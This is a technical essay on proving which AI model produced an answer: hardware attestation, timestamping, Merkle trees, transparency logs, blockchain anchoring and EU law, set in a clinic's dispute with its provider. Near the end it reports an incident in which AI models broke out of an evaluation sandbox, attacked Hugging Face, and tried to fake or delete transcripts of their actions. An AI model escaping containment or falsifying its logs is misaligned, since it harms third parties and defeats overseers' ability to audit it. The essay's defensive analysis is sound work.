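When the clinic's question arrives, the code produces an input attestation:

σ_in = Sign(Hash(x), nonce)

After M answers, it produces an inference attestation:

σ_inf = Sign(Hash(π, σ_in, σ_M, y), nonce)

Here π is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the provider places before every question. Each attestation also carries a label for its type, so nobody can pass off an input attestation as a model attestation. The inference attestation includes the other two in its hash, so the hash no longer matches if the provider substitutes an attestation for a different model or question.

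To check the chain, the clinic verifies the signatures up to the roots of Intel and NVIDIA and confirms that the nonce is its own. It hashes x and compares the result with the input attestation. It compares the hash of the weights with the value M's owner published. Finally, it recomputes a hash from π, the two earlier attestations and y, and compares it with the hash in the inference attestation.

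The provider may want to keep π secret. Duddu and He assume that the owner of a private system prompt publishes a commitment to it, such as a hash, for the verifier to check against. The clinic has good reason to insist on this commitment, since a provider could use π to make M give shorter, cheaper answers without changing x or the weights.

The clinic also has to check the measurement of the code that produced the attestations. The hash of M's weights may be public, so a program that never loaded M could copy that hash into a report. In the prototype, one script produces every attestation by hashing the inputs and outputs after a computation finishes, so the premise about f applies to that script and the software around it.

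The prototype includes a filter, a second language model that inspects each answer for private data and rewrites the answers it flags. Separate attestations cover the inspection and the rewriting, and both refer back to the inference attestation. If the filter rewrites y, the clinic receives only the rewritten text, so it cannot recompute the hash in the inference attestation. It must rely on the measured script to have linked the rewritten text to M.

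Duddu and He state that the hashes reveal nothing about the private values. This is true of a long patient history, but anyone can guess a short entry such as "yes", hash it and compare the two hashes. Adding a random value, called a salt, to the text before hashing prevents this. Duddu and He mention salts for the case where one report covers several parties.

### A new report for every answer, or a key made inside the TEE

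Jin and colleagues request a new hardware report for every answer. On AWS Nitro Enclaves, generating a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about 5, while producing an answer took more than two seconds. The delay hardly matters to someone waiting for one answer, but a service with thousands of simultaneous customers would have to produce thousands of reports.

Alternatively, the program can create a signing key inside the TEE. As with key release, it generates a key pair and includes the public key in a hardware report. Here it does so once, at start-up, and then signs the hashes for each question and answer with the private key. The clinic checks the hardware report once and after that checks only ordinary signatures.

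Duddu and He measured both methods. In a test in which several parties asked questions about one document, hardware reports added 0.07–0.13% to the running time, and signatures from an in-TEE key added 0.003–0.005%. In another test, hardware reports took roughly 6 to 11 milliseconds per party, and signatures from the key took about half a millisecond. Hardware reports already added little time on this system, so the case for a separate key is stronger on a platform as slow as the one Jin and colleagues used.

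One hardware report can also cover a batch of answers. The program makes each customer's question and answer into a leaf of a Merkle tree and has the hardware sign the root. With four customers, A to D, C receives D's leaf and the combined hash of A's and B's leaves. C can then use these and its own leaf to recompute the root.

The two methods differ in what an attacker can do after exploiting a bug. A fresh report contains the measurement and the hash of the answer in one hardware-signed document. With an in-TEE key, the connection between the measurement and the hash depends on the key staying secret. If a bug exposes the key, an attacker can sign false answers on an ordinary computer for as long as customers accept the key. With fresh reports, a similar bug lets the attacker request false reports only while controlling the running program, unless the attacker also has the chip's own attestation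 key.

An in-TEE private key that exists only in protected memory disappears when the machine restarts. Six months later, the machine probably cannot produce a new report for the old key, so the clinic needs to have saved the original hardware report and its certificates along with the signed answer.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in July 2026, proposes a standard format for such records. A receipt binds together hashes of the model, the request, the response and the attestation document, each in its own field, so a clinic could tell which hardware report belongs to which answer. The draft is still a work in progress.

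### What commercial services attest

Venice sells access to many AI models and offers some of them in TEEs. Venice's *TEE E2EE models* states that the enclave protects the weights and the customer's data while the model runs. This protection keeps outsiders from reading the weights, but it does not show the customer which weights are being used.

The programmer Juraj Bednar, who wrote an open-source tool for connecting to Venice, examined the service in August 2026. Bednar explains in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* that the tool encrypts the prompt with a key from a TDX attestation report. A gateway that Phala operates decrypts the prompt inside a TEE and passes it to a router, which passes it to a machine with a GPU. The gateway checks the router's attestation before sending it anything, and customers can rely on that check to the extent that they have verified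 the gateway's code. Bednar confirmed the chain as far as the router.

The measured claims did not cover the serving software or the model weights. The gateway built its program at start-up using an unmeasured stored cache, so the measurement identified the source code but not the finished program. The attestation also could not show whether someone had installed a key that gave them administrator access to the TEE.

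In a longer summary posted under the name Juraj (2026), he added that the gateway recorded a failed check of the next machine but forwarded the prompt anyway. The gateway also did not publish the challenge it sent to that machine, so a customer could not rule out that the machine had answered with an old report.

If the clinic used this service, it could get correct hashes of x and y, signed by a gateway with a valid measurement. But the program f behind the signature would be a relay. Even if the relay works correctly, its commitment to the question it forwarded and the answer it received doesn't establish which model wrote the answer. Juraj treats the identity of the weights as a matter of correctness, not confidentiality, because a swapped model gives worse answers but does not leak the prompt. That distinction is fair for customers who mainly want privacy, but the clinic's dispute is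 about correctness.

Providers sometimes swap models. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public dashboard that tests attested AI services every day, reports that on 5 May 2026 the provider NEAR AI silently substituted Qwen3.5-122B-A10B for the DeepSeek-V3.1 that a customer's software had requested. The software detected the swap by comparing the returned model name with the one it had requested. A name is weak evidence unless measured code controls the name field, because a provider could otherwise hide a swap by returning the expected name.

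In a May 2026 copy of the dashboard, only one of 22 listings, a Venice model, passed every automated check. Seven of the others had returned an error or timed out, so the count partly reflects unreliable services. None of the automated checks compares the model's weights with a published hash, so a service could pass them all without showing which model it runs.

*Remote Attestation*, from the language model developer Cohere, describes a more complete check of the software in its Model Vault Encrypted service, which runs on AMD and Intel hardware. The evidence covers the firmware, the kernel, the inference workload, the rules for which containers may run, and the GPU's firmware and driver. Cohere publishes the code so that others can rebuild it and confirm the expected measurements. The report data includes an encryption key, and the customer's software does not connect if the checks fail.

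Every response from Cohere's service comes with an attestation certificate that covers the policy, the CPU, the GPU and the software. The documentation does not list a hash of the weights, the question or the answer. During the session, the clinic could be confident that its question went to the approved software, because only the TEE could decrypt it. This is hard to prove to an auditor, because encrypted sessions normally use secret keys that both ends hold, so the clinic could have fabricated its own record. A certificate that does not include the answer does not help establish what the answer was.

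Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the largest providers (AWS Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Anthropic and OpenAI) for a taxonomy published in September 2026. None of them offered attested inference through its programming interface, which business customers use to send questions to a model. Amazon and Google rent out protected machines but did not extend that protection to customers of their model services. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a design for confidential inference in 2025, but Ansari found no documentation of such a service from Anthropic.

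Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' intermediate reasoning, and their services use the signatures to recognise that reasoning when a customer sends it back in a later request. The signatures come from the companies rather than from attested hardware, and they do not cover the whole path from question to final answer.

Ansari estimates that attested inference could reach customers within two or three years of a regulator requiring it, and says it is unavailable because of product decisions rather than missing technology. He estimates that certificates binding each answer to its input and weights need roughly five to ten years of research. That seems pessimistic for models that fit on one GPU, given the prototype by Duddu and He. The estimate is harder to judge for the largest models, which run across many GPUs.

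Meta uses attested inference for AI features in WhatsApp, where the app on the user's phone checks the server's attestation. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of the system by the security firm Trail of Bits. Before the review, the server's attestation reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the phone, so the phone could not tell a new report from an old one.

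Other large companies have been working on privacy. AWS says its operators have no technical means of accessing customer data in Mantle, the newer engine behind Bedrock. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI employee, explores how remote attestation could support guarantees about data handling. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed safeguards that work across several conversations for customers whose prompts and answers OpenAI does not keep.

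Restricting who can read x does not show which model produced y. Zero retention also makes a later dispute harder for the provider to resolve, because the provider no longer has x or y. The clinic would have to rely on whatever it had saved.

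## How timestamps and ledgers show that a record has not changed

Suppose the clinic saved question x and answer y on the day it received the answer. Six months later, the provider can claim that the clinic edited its copy, and the clinic can claim that the provider edited its log. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes the general problem. Someone can change a digital file without leaving any trace on the disk, whereas tampering with a laboratory notebook that has numbered, sewn-in pages leaves traces.

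The simplest remedy is what Haber and Stornetta call a digital safety-deposit box, where the clinic sends the record to an outside service that notes the date and keeps a copy. But the service then holds patient data, needs space for every document, may lose or damage the copy, and may agree to lie about the date. Sending only the hash keeps the patient data private and takes up less space. If the service also signs the hash together with the date and returns the result, the clinic can check it at once and the service doesn't need to store anything. The service could still lie about the date, and timestamping methods differ mainly in how they handle that risk.

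### From many records to one published hash

If two programs write the same log entry with its fields in different orders, the hashes will differ. The clinic and the provider therefore need a rule that turns each record into exactly one sequence of bytes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system for recording what AI agents do. The system uses a strict version of CBOR, a compact data format, which fixes the order of the fields and the encoding of numbers. It does not use the more common JSON format because programs differ in how they write JSON's decimal numbers, field order and some characters.

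The provider can then link its records in a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before it. If the provider alters record 500, the hash stored in record 501 no longer matches. Correcting the stored hash changes the hash of record 501, so the provider must also correct record 502 and every later record in the log.

A provider that controls the whole log can make all of these corrections. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, points out that a hash chain does not prevent this and recommends placing the chain's latest hash with an outside timestamping service, a public blockchain or a similar service. Anyone who holds that hash can detect a rewritten chain, because the new chain produces a different hash.

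Checking one record against a chain can be slow. If the provider publishes one hash for every million records, the clinic may have to work through a million records to link its own to the published hash. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, solved this with a Merkle tree, which also lets one hardware report cover a batch of answers.

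Suppose the provider writes 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records in a day. Hashing them in pairs leaves 524,288 hashes after the first round and a single hash, called the root, after the twentieth. The provider publishes the root.

To show that the clinic's record was in the tree, the provider supplies 20 hashes, one from each round. The clinic starts from the hash of its own record, combines these with it one at a time, and should arrive at the published root. With the common hash function SHA-256, each hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof takes 640 bytes, plus 20 bits to show whether each hash goes on the left or right. Doubling the number of records adds one more hash to the proof.

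The provider has to publish the root somewhere it cannot alter later. Bayer and colleagues suggested newspaper advertisements, since libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with Surety's then-current hash circled in the *New York Times*.

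### Timestamp authorities and linked timestamps

A timestamp authority is an organisation that signs hashes together with the current time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), the internet standard also known as RFC 3161, defines the messages. The clinic sends a hash and can add a nonce. The authority returns a signed token with the hash, the time, a serial number and, optionally, the accuracy of its clock. The authority must not examine the hash beyond checking its length. The token shows that somebody had the hash at that time, but does not identify who requested it.

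The clinic has to trust the authority's clock, its honesty and its protection of the signing key. Anyone who steals the key can sign tokens with any past date, so Adams and colleagues warn that after a theft nobody can trust any token signed with that key, even one issued before the theft. They suggest that the authority keep its own record of every token it issues, or that the customer get tokens from two authorities, so that a forger needs both keys.

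Haber and Stornetta wanted a method that would work even if the service was dishonest. Their service numbers the requests and returns a signed certificate for each one:

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, hₙ, Lₙ)

Here n is the number of the request, tₙ the time, IDₙ the client's number and hₙ the hash that the client submitted. Lₙ links the certificate to the previous request:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, hₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

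After the next request, the service gives the client the identity of the person or organization that made it. Suppose that in June the provider and the service conspire to give a rewritten log entry a January date. The next certificate issued in January would have to contain the new entry's hash, but another client already has that certificate. The clinic's auditor can ask that client for the certificate and see that the hash is missing. The service also can't give a document a future date, because the document's certificate would need to include hashes from requests not yet made.

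The remaining attack is to fabricate a series of certificates long enough that the auditor gives up before reaching an honest client. Publishing hashes regularly makes this much harder, since a false series would have to lead to a hash already in print. The scheme also depends on clients keeping their certificates. Haber and Stornetta therefore describe a version that links each request to several earlier ones, so an auditor can get confirmation from any of several clients.

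They also proposed a scheme with no central service, in which the document's hash determines, as if at random, which k clients must sign the date. Someone who wants a false date has to keep altering the document until its hash selects only accomplices. If half of all clients are dishonest and k is 80, that takes about 2⁸⁰ (a trillion trillion) attempts.

### Transparency logs and SCITT

A transparency log is a public append-only list whose keeper can be caught if it removes entries or shows different people different versions. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, says the system is meant to let anyone notice suspect certificates and audit the logs.

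Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, generalise the idea to signed statements of any kind. Their architecture is called SCITT, for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. If the provider used it for the clinic's answer, the process would run as follows:

1. The provider writes a statement that M answered x with y, and signs it. If the content is sensitive, the statement can contain a hash instead.
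2. The provider submits the signed statement to a transparency service.
3. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts. The policy is itself an entry in the log.
4. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log includes the statement.
5. The provider attaches the receipt to the statement and sends both to the clinic.

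The clinic can check the receipt without contacting the service if it has the service's public key. A separate document, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the receipt format. The format also allows consistency proofs, which show that a later version of the log still contains everything in an earlier version, in the same order.

A dishonest service could keep two versions of the log and show one to the clinic and the other to an auditor. Each version would pass its own checks. The conflicting receipts would be signed evidence against the service, but only if the clinic and the auditor compared them. The clinic therefore relies on the service being honest or on somebody auditing it. The service's signature on a receipt shows that the provider made the statement, which may still be false.

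Microsoft runs a log of this type, its Signing Transparency Ledger, for software that some of its own services have signed. The verifier hashes three components of an entry, combines the result with the hashes in the proof to get the root, and checks the service's signature on that root. The receipt omits the root so that a carelessly written verifier cannot skip the calculation and accept a root that the service supplied.

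Microsoft's log runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs) on AMD SEV-SNP, which are meant to stop the operator from bypassing the registration policy. In its documentation, Microsoft describes receipts as verifiable "without trusting the service", but acknowledges that a compromised TEE platform could let an attacker produce diverging versions of the log. An operator could also restart the service from an older copy after a failure, which would drop the latest entries. Microsoft advises customers to keep their receipts and, whenever the service's identity changes, to check that the new log still contains the entries those receipts cover.

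The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the SCITT architecture in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, RFC 9943, along with the receipt format, RFC 9942. In late November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed the programming interface as in the final editing queue and the receipt profile that Microsoft's log uses as still under review, with a discussion scheduled for 17 December. It also listed 39 related documents, many of them individual proposals for recording what AI agents do. Anyone can submit such a proposal, so a product built on one does not yet follow an agreed standard.

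### Blockchains and the Agent Flight Recorder

To anchor records on a blockchain, the provider sends the root in a transaction, and the block that includes the transaction supplies the date. The clinic relies on the chain's many operators collectively to keep the entry in place and readable.

| Method | What the clinic keeps | Whom or what it relies on for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | A signed token | The authority's honesty, clock and key |
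| Linked timestamps | A certificate or a Merkle proof | Other clients' certificates, or copies of the published hash |
| Transparency log | A receipt | The log's operator, or auditors who compare versions |
| Public blockchain | A Merkle proof and the location of the root | The chain's operators as a group |

For each action an AI agent takes, the Agent Flight Recorder records the action the model proposed, the safety rules a program checked, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also records the documents and other material the agent used, the software versions, and any other agent that requested the action. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because recording it would raise privacy and intellectual property concerns.

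The recorder stores the full content of each event separately, and can encrypt it. The hash chain contains short records with a hash of that content. After every 100 events, in the standard configuration, the system builds a Merkle tree with root Mₜ and combines it with the result for the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

Only Rₜ and a pointer to the previous value go on the blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next pointer no longer matches. Each event can have its own encryption key, so the operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. An auditor who obtains the key for a whole batch, for instance through a court order, can read everything in it.

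Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the system mainly on simulated agents. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds in total, which they report as added time. Plain logging took 20 microseconds in the same test, so the protection itself added about 27. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, but a working system could do this in the background. Each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in the plain log.

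The cost of anchoring depends on batch size and the chain used. Layer-2 networks process transactions more cheaply than the main Ethereum blockchain and settle the results on it. The researchers measured the computation needed for 100 anchors on a test network, then used assumed prices to project the cost for 100,000 events.

| Events per batch | Time between anchors, at one event per second | Cost on a layer-2 network | Cost on Ethereum itself |
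|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

An attacker who takes over the machine can still rewrite any record that has not yet been anchored, so longer gaps between anchors leave more records exposed. Many layer-2 networks depend on a single computer to order transactions. If that computer fails, new anchors may be late, but the old ones remain valid.

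To test detection, the researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The plain log revealed none of the changes. The hash chain alone revealed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last event because no later record contained its hash. Adding the Merkle trees revealed those too.

The system could detect forks, in which the operator keeps two versions of the log, only with anchoring, because each version is internally consistent but only one matches the root on the chain. The full system detected all ten attempts of each kind and raised no false alarms. This result is expected with a sound hash function, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

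Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite to be enough for internal audits. Where two parties have agreed on an auditor in advance, a timestamp authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a public blockchain. They see the case for a blockchain in disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral third party, for example when one company's AI agent passes a task to another company's agent and the result causes harm.

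The argument is reasonable, but a blockchain doesn't remove all need for agreement. The parties still have to know which account belongs to the recorder and who will keep and disclose the original records. The researchers did not build a version with a timestamp authority for comparison. The clinic and its provider would gain little from a public chain, because their existing contract could name one or two timestamp authorities.

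### What a matching hash establishes

If the clinic's record leads to the anchored root, the clinic can claim that these exact bytes existed by the time of anchoring and have not changed since. The provider could have written the entry earlier, or written it at the time of anchoring and backdated it.

Haber and Stornetta therefore treat a timestamp as evidence only that nobody has backdated a document, unless creating the document and timestamping it are a single event. They give the example of a telephone exchange that needs linking information from the previous call before it can process the next one. The clinic's contract could require the provider to anchor every answer within a minute, but someone would have to watch for late anchors.

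Anchoring records promptly is useful because the provider doesn't yet know which answers will cause trouble. Haber and Stornetta describe a company that routinely timestamps all its documents. By the time it learns which ones are incriminating and how it would need to change them, it is too late. This protects the clinic against a provider that decides in June to rewrite a January entry, but not against one that falsified the entry from the start or never logged the answer.

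The claim also depends on someone keeping the original record. Haber and Stornetta treat a timestamp as invalid if its holder cannot produce the matching document. If the only copy is on the provider's servers, the provider can delete it, and the clinic can then prove nothing about y from the root. The clinic should keep the exact bytes of the record, the hashes that lead to the root, and any token or receipt.

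The hash function must also remain secure. If researchers find a practical way to produce two texts with the same hash, a provider could prepare a harmless entry and a harmful one, anchor their shared hash and later present whichever suits it. Haber and Stornetta note that such a discovery would cast doubt on all earlier timestamps, whereas payments that relied on the same function would stay valid. Their example of a practical hash function was MD4, which cryptographers later broke.

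Old evidence stays reliable if it is timestamped again with a newer method before the old one fails. In 1991 Haber and Stornetta proposed timestamping only the certificate again. A year later, with Bayer, they corrected this and said the new timestamp has to cover the document and the certificate together. The certificate contains only the old hash, so once the old hash function is broken, a different document could match it.

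Finally, the clinic must still be able to read the published root. Libraries keep old newspapers, so a root printed in one remains available. The clinic can check a signed token or receipt offline if it has saved the certificates. A root on a blockchain is useful only as long as somebody keeps a copy of the chain.

### Legal effect in the European Union

The EU's eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic signatures and related services, gives extra legal weight to qualified timestamps, which come from issuers approved by a national supervisory body. Under Article 41, courts presume that the date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed. If the clinic presented such a timestamp, the provider would have to prove that the date or time was wrong or that the data had changed. A 2024 amendment added qualified electronic ledgers, for which courts presume that the records are intact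 and in the correct chronological order. Neither presumption covers whether the contents of a record are true.

Qualified providers must create and manage a qualified ledger, so a root on an ordinary public blockchain does not carry the presumption. Courts may still consider it, since the regulation forbids them to reject an electronic ledger merely because it is not qualified. A qualified timestamp requires trusting a single organisation, but it gives the clinic a stronger legal position in an EU dispute than the blockchain would. For this reason, Racioppi (2026) plans to use qualified timestamps on the log roots of *Mandato*, a system still under construction for controlling and logging the actions of AI agents.

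Article 12 of the EU's AI Act separately requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. Racioppi argues that the ability to show that these logs are complete and intact matters most for this duty. That goes further than the Act, which, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, does not prescribe blockchains or any cryptographic protection against tampering. A provider could therefore keep the required log in an ordinary database that it can edit.

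The Act as adopted in 2024 applied this duty from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A provider's date therefore depends on the final text of that amendment and on how the law classifies its system.

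## Which kinds of cheating each method exposes

This section assumes that the hardware and the ledger work as designed, so nobody can extract the chip's keys or change or remove what the ledger holds. It also assumes that the provider uses a thorough version of each method. Every answer comes with an attestation report that covers the program, M's weights, the question x, the answer y and a nonce from the clinic, and the provider anchors the hash of every log entry within a minute. What the clinic can prove six months later then depends on how the provider cheated.

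### A cheaper model or an altered question

The simplest way for a provider to save money is to run something smaller than M. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of model substitution, gives the example of a provider that replaces a 405-billion-parameter Llama model with the 70-billion version, or with a lower-precision copy of the larger model. The customer sees only the answers, so the swap is hard to detect.

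Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for such swaps in "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They tested 24 models at three of these services by comparing the answers with each model's "fingerprint". Eleven failed the test and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a failed fingerprint test suggests substitution but does not prove it. The services are also grey-market, so the figures do not indicate how often a provider under contract to a clinic would cheat.

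If a provider replaces model M with a cheaper one, attestation exposes the swap because the provider cannot produce a report containing the hashes of both M and the answer. If it runs the cheaper model in a trusted execution environment, the report contains that model's hash. If it uses an ordinary machine, it has no report for the answer, and a genuine report from an earlier run of M contains the hash of a different answer.

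Anchoring does not expose the swap, because the entry that attributes y to M was false from the start and has not changed. But if the clinic learns of the swap in some other way, perhaps from a former employee, the provider cannot replace the entry with one that names the cheaper model.

Now suppose the provider runs M but cuts half of the long patient history in x to save computing time. The report contains the hash of the shortened question, which does not match the hash of the clinic's copy. The clinic would miss the change if the measured program hashed x before shortening it.

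With anchoring, the result depends on which version the provider logged. If the log contains the full question, the clinic will see nothing wrong. If it contains the shortened one, the clinic can point to the difference, and the provider can no longer put the missing half back. But the provider may claim that the clinic sent the short version. The clinic could rebut this with a receipt for the full question signed by the provider. The clinic's own anchored copy would show only that it had the full question at the time, not that it sent it.

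### Edited logs, old reports and lost records

If the provider edits any field of a log entry after the dispute begins, the entry no longer matches the anchored hash. An attestation report that the clinic has saved also exposes changes to x and y, since it contains their hashes, but it does not cover other fields, such as the time of the answer or the name of the employee who reviewed it.

A hash chain without an outside anchor protects the log much less. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a software library that hash-chains records of AI-assisted decisions in fields such as auditing and healthcare. In 2,000 trials, the software detected every edit, deletion, insertion and reordering. But the simulated attacker never recomputed the rest of the chain after a change, which a provider that controls the storage could do. Nakrani acknowledges this gap and leaves outside anchoring to future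 work.

A provider could also save a genuine report from January, when it did run M, and present it in June. Because the report contains hashes of x and y, it matches only the same question and answer. But customers do repeat questions, and the provider could then return the stored answer with the old report. The nonce exposes this, since the clinic chose a new one in June.

Anchoring is less useful for catching a provider that reuses an old report. An anchor shows that the chip signed the report by a certain date, but the clinic wants to know the earliest date the chip could have signed it. If the provider had anchored the report in January, that ledger entry would reveal the reuse, but only to someone who looked for it.

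Genuine reports can also mislead when they do not belong together. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes two certificates for software whose source code is secret. One TEE certifies that the source code produced a particular program, and another certifies the results of automated security checks on it. A dishonest developer might pair the build certificate of a flawed program with the audit certificate of a clean one. The verifier catches this by checking whether both certificates contain the same source-code hash. The linked attestations that Duddu and He designed guard against the same trick.

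Neither method helps much if the original record is gone. If the provider's storage fails and the clinic did not keep y, the report and the ledger supply only hashes. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through a similar case with invented records. A company requires a person to approve certain emails before its AI agent sends them, but it has lost the log that should contain one of the approvals. Someone may still have given that approval, even though it does not appear in the surviving records. Zhao's verdict is therefore "undecidable", and the auditor reports the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping. The clinic's contract could make the provider liable for any record it fails to keep.

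### A record that was false from the start

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes anchoring records of AI agents on a blockchain and is careful about what this would prove. The paper separates integrity (nobody has changed the record), time (the record existed by a certain date), order (which event came first), authorised anchoring (an approved component submitted the hash) and capture authenticity (the record was true to the event). These distinctions make it possible to set out, step by step, why anchoring cannot repair a false record:

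1. The provider's software writes the entry before it computes the hash. By then the entry is already true or false.
2. The hash depends only on the bytes of the entry. The sentence "M answered x with y" has the same hash whether or not M ran, so a match six months later establishes integrity and nothing about M.
3. The ledger supplies a date by which the entry existed. A false entry can exist by that date as easily as a true one.
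4. The ledger also fixes an order, but it is the order in which hashes arrived. Fees and network delays can affect it, and even a correct order would only be the order of the provider's statements.
5. A signature can show that an authorised component submitted the hash. Whoever controls that component can make it sign a false entry.

A false entry passes the same checks as a true one, so the clinic cannot use those checks to tell them apart. Brömme gives the example of a compromised recorder that suppresses the real message and uses the ledger to "anchor a benign substitute record".

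Nakrani states that AuditWeave assumes events are "recorded honestly at capture time". That assumption may be reasonable for an accountant worried about later tampering, but it is what the two sides in the clinic's dispute disagree about.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on aider, a program that connects a language model to a programmer's files and logs the session. They added a hash chain to the log and then made aider falsify it. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. The researchers also kept their own log, outside aider, of the messages between aider and the model. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 falsifications.

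If a measured program inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) hashes the weights, the question and the answer, the provider no longer controls how that part of the record is created. Attestation doesn't verify information that comes from outside the TEE. Suppose the log also states that a doctor reviewed the answer before the clinic received it. The measured program can include this statement in a report, but if the statement comes from a form that the provider's staff fill in, the hardware will sign it even if it is false.

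### What prompt anchoring still protects

No system can vouch for entries that a machine writes after an attacker has taken it over. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, treat this as a limit on every possible solution, since from that moment the machine writes whatever the attacker wants. The entries from before the attack can still be protected. In their design, the machine authenticates entry j with a secret key Aⱼ, computes the next key from it and deletes the old one:

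Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the intruder cannot forge the first 500 entries. The intruder can delete them, but a trusted machine elsewhere will notice when the two machines next communicate. Schneier and Kelsey add that cryptography can only detect deletion, and preventing it takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout.

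The design protects an honest provider against an intruder. It doesn't protect against a provider that is dishonest from the start, because that provider can keep a copy of every key and its log has no entries from an earlier, honest period to protect.

The intruder may be an AI system. Brömme wrote in response to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts of the models' actions.

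Sending hashes to an outside ledger promptly reduces how much history an attacker can rewrite, but the attacker can still falsify entries that have not yet been anchored. Suppose the provider anchors its log at the start of every minute, and an intruder takes over at 14:00:30 on 3 June. The intruder can falsify the last 30 seconds and everything that follows, but cannot change anything from before 14:00 without creating a mismatch with the anchored hashes. Schneier and Kelsey describe the interval as something the system's designer can adjust. If they expected attackers to take over a machine about once a minute, they would have it send out its entries at least that often.

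Todd, the programmer behind OpenTimestamps, a free service that anchors hashes on the Bitcoin blockchain, describes how anchoring helps after a break-in at a data centre. If auditors know when the break-in happened, they can set aside the records that existed before it and concentrate on the rest. Todd expects Bitcoin's dates to be accurate to within two or three hours, so a clinic that wants dates accurate to within a minute needs a timestamp authority or a faster ledger.

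An early date can also make certain lies implausible. Todd gives the example of an archived web page presented in a lawsuit. A forger would have had to break into the archive before anyone knew there would be a lawsuit, although the timestamp does not show that the page is authentic. This reasoning does not help the clinic if the provider already had a motive to cheat in January, and the motive to save money on computing exists from the first day. Todd also notes that someone who foresaw a dispute could have timestamped two conflicting versions of a chat and later produced the convenient one.

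### Events that nobody logged

A log can have gaps even when no one is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running AI coding agents, accepts one tool call (a request to run a command) per turn. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the unmodified software with one company's model and found tool calls missing from the log in 19 of 28 runs, with no sign in those logs that anything was missing.

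Hashing such a log preserves the gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore name completeness as an explicit non-goal of their Agent Flight Recorder, and Zhao offers a proof that signatures and anchors cannot establish it. Applied to the clinic, the proof starts with the provider's claim that every answer it sent in January came from M. In one possible history, the claim is true. In another, the provider also sent one answer from a cheaper model and never logged it. The auditor reads the same log in both cases, with the same valid signatures and the same anchored hash. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so an auditor who wants never to be wrong has to answer "undecidable".

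The proof also applies to attestation reports if the provider chooses which ones to submit. A thousand valid reports establish that M gave a thousand answers, but they don't rule out another answer from a different machine. Disproving the provider's claim is easier, because it takes only one authenticated answer from a different model.

To support the claim, the auditor needs a record from someone the provider does not control. Dai and colleagues tested such a record by altering 66 logs, each in one place, and comparing them with the log they had kept outside. They fixed the rules for the comparison before the runs. The comparison exposed 64 of the alterations. It raised no false alarms among 84 unaltered logs, though it correctly reported 15 in which SWE-agent had dropped calls.

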